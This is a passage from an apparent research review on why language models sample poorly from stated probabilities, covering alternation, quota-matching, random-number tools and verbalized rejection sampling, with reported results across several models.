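Fine-tuning also makes models favour a single answer when they choose only once. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared 15 models before and after fine-tuning, and all 15 chose random numbers less evenly afterwards. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, followed OLMo-2 through three stages of fine-tuning, and its choices moved further from the requested probabilities at each stage. Further training on text without instructions did not have this effect in another model.

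A strong preference for one answer at each flip could lead a model to alternate. If the model is nearly certain of each flip, it can write both heads and tails only by changing which side it favors based on the earlier flips, and switching every time is the simplest way to keep the two sides equal. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) asked 25 open-weight models for random series of two symbols and found that strong preferences were common. For most pairs of symbols, one symbol was at least twice as likely as the other in more than three quarters of the steps. The probabilities were closer to equal for 0 and 1, and those series also passed more tests of randomness, perhaps because strings of 0s and 1s are common in training text.

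### Current models and their own past choices

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six recent models with a prompt that named two letters and told the model to choose one with a stated probability, such as 1/3, and the other the rest of the time. Each request began a new conversation, so the model could not see its earlier answers.

When the probabilities were unequal, the models that reasoned before answering almost always chose the more likely letter. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so every time, and GPT-6 Luna did so in 954 of 960 decisions. A model that never chooses a letter with a probability of 1/3 misses that letter's correct share by 33 percentage points. At even odds, most models favoured the letter named in the instruction.

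Foster then had the models make ten decisions in a row while showing them a list of their earlier choices. The table compares how often they chose the named letter at even odds in these series and in similar ones without the list.

| Model | Without past choices | With past choices |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 63% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 94% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37% | 49% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 74% | 50% |
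| Qwen3.8 27B | 66% | 50% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 88% | 65% |

The shares came much closer to 50%, but mainly because the models alternated. All except Nemotron switched letters between consecutive decisions 80% to 99% of the time, which made their choices predictable. Nemotron switched only 41% of the time and often chose the same letter eight or nine times out of ten.

*B-score* (Vo, Taesiri and colleagues, 2025) found that models give less biased answers to random-choice questions when they can see their previous answers. Foster's results show that choices may become more predictable even as their overall proportions improve, so better proportions can be misleading.

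The balance was also too exact. All 48 of Gemma 4's series and 46 of Qwen3.8's contained exactly five of each letter. A fair coin would do this in about 12 series out of 48 on average. When the stated probability was 1/3, Gemma 4 chose the named letter exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 series, and Qwen3.8 did so in 41. Independent choices would again give about 12. These two models seemed to be matching a target count in each series.

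The other four models could not produce unequal shares by simply alternating, and they mostly kept choosing the more likely letter. Across 960 decisions with unequal probabilities, Haiku chose the less likely letter five times, Gemini 17 times and Luna 25 times. The expected count was about 166.

### Getting randomness from outside

A language model that is told how to randomise still needs a source of random numbers. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o work through a sampling procedure step by step, but its answers were nearly as far from the requested probabilities as before. The procedure required the model to supply a random number itself. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of replies.

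A random-number tool solves this problem. Foster gave the six models one that returned a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. To choose a letter with probability 1/3, a model can pick it whenever the number is below 1/3. The models used the tool for nearly every decision in the simple task. Their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what perfect randomisation would produce over the same number of decisions.

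But a model with a random number tool might not use it. In a game where one player wins by matching the other's choice, Gemma 4 drew a random number in 98% of decisions when neither option looked better. When one prize was larger than the rest, it did so in only 7% of decisions and usually went for the larger prize. An opponent could have exploited this predictability. Code that makes the random choice before the model receives the question would avoid the problem.

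Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, proposed a remedy in which the model only accepts or rejects flips from outside. They call it verbalized rejection sampling. For a coin that should land heads 75% of the time, it works as follows:

1. Ordinary code flips a fair coin.
2. A prompt tells the model the target probability, the fair coin's probability and the result of the flip.
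3. The model decides whether to accept the result. It should always accept heads, and accept tails one third of the time.
4. If the model rejects the result, the code flips again and sends a new prompt.

In general, if a result has probability P under the target and Q under the fair coin, the model should accept it with probability

P / (M × Q)

M is the larger of the ratios P/Q for heads and tails. In the example, the ratios are 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 for heads and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for tails, so M is 1.5. The model accepts heads with probability 1 and tails with probability 1/3. Out of 600 fair flips, it would keep all 300 heads and 100 of the 300 tails, so 75% of the kept flips would be heads.

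The model still has to choose at random which tails to accept, and random choices are difficult for models. But the method reduces the effect of mistakes. If the model accepted half the tails instead of a third, it would keep 300 heads and 150 tails, or 67% heads instead of 75%. An error of 17 points in the acceptance rate becomes an error of 8 points in the share of heads.

Xiao and colleagues tested the method on four models with 101 target probabilities. For Llama 3.1, the average error fell from about 20 percentage points to 6. For most combinations of model and wording, it fell by more than half.

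Part of the improvement came from the prompt. When the code always proposed the same result, so that the model had to supply all the randomness, Llama 3.1's average error was still only about 12 points. But the model often miscalculated the acceptance probability in this version, and telling it to use the correct formula raised the error to about 18 points. So the prompt seems to have helped for reasons unrelated to correct reasoning about probability.

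When the target is a fair coin, it is the same as the outside coin, so M is 1 and the model should accept every flip. All the randomness then comes from the code. Xiao and colleagues also used a separate request for each decision and measured only the overall shares, so they did not test whether the method stops a model from alternating when it can see its earlier flips.

### A false belief or a balanced-looking list?

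If a model alternated because it believed that chance corrects itself, it should also expect reversals from coins it does not control. The evidence mostly suggests that models do not expect them. GPT-4 always answered Bini and colleagues' question about a fair coin correctly, but when Van Koevering and Kleinberg had it continue a series after one head, it gave another head a probability of 0.1%.

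Qwen3.8 27B shows a similar difference. When Li and colleagues fixed the rate of heads, past flips barely changed its estimate for the next toss. But in Foster's task, the same model switched from its last choice at least 80% of the time. Although the two tasks differed in other ways, a general belief that chance corrects itself should have affected both.

Gemma 4's quota-filling is consistent with both the gambler's fallacy and a correct understanding of independence. Its choices resemble draws without replacement from an urn of ten balls, similar to how a believer in the law of small numbers imagines coin flips. But a writer who understood independence perfectly would make the same choices if they wanted the finished list to match the stated probabilities.

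Foster's prompt allows for that interpretation, because it said that every decision used the same probabilities but not that the decisions should be independent. Someone who asks for ten examples from a group that is 70% women may well want seven women. Jang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o wrote a whole list of examples in one reply, the shares were within about 3 percentage points of the target on average, compared with about 52 points when it gave one answer per request. The high alternation rate for medical trials may have a similar explanation, since researchers often balance treatment groups on purpose. However, a balanced list doesn't help someone who needs unpredictable choices.

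The sequences people invent are also a poor guide to their beliefs. Farmer and colleagues found no significant link between alternating often and believing that tails is due after a run of heads.

When Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked the small version of Llama 3 for letters separated by spaces, it alternated 65% of the time. Without spaces, it alternated only 38% of the time, less than a fair coin would. GPT-4's rate also fell, from 68% to 60%. Neither a false belief nor a preference for balance explains why spacing matters so much. At least in the Llama models, the habit of alternating too much seems tied to particular kinds of text. A more direct test of belief would show a model the same flips in the same format, described once as its own choices and once as someone else's fair coin flips, and compare the probabilities it gives to the next flip.
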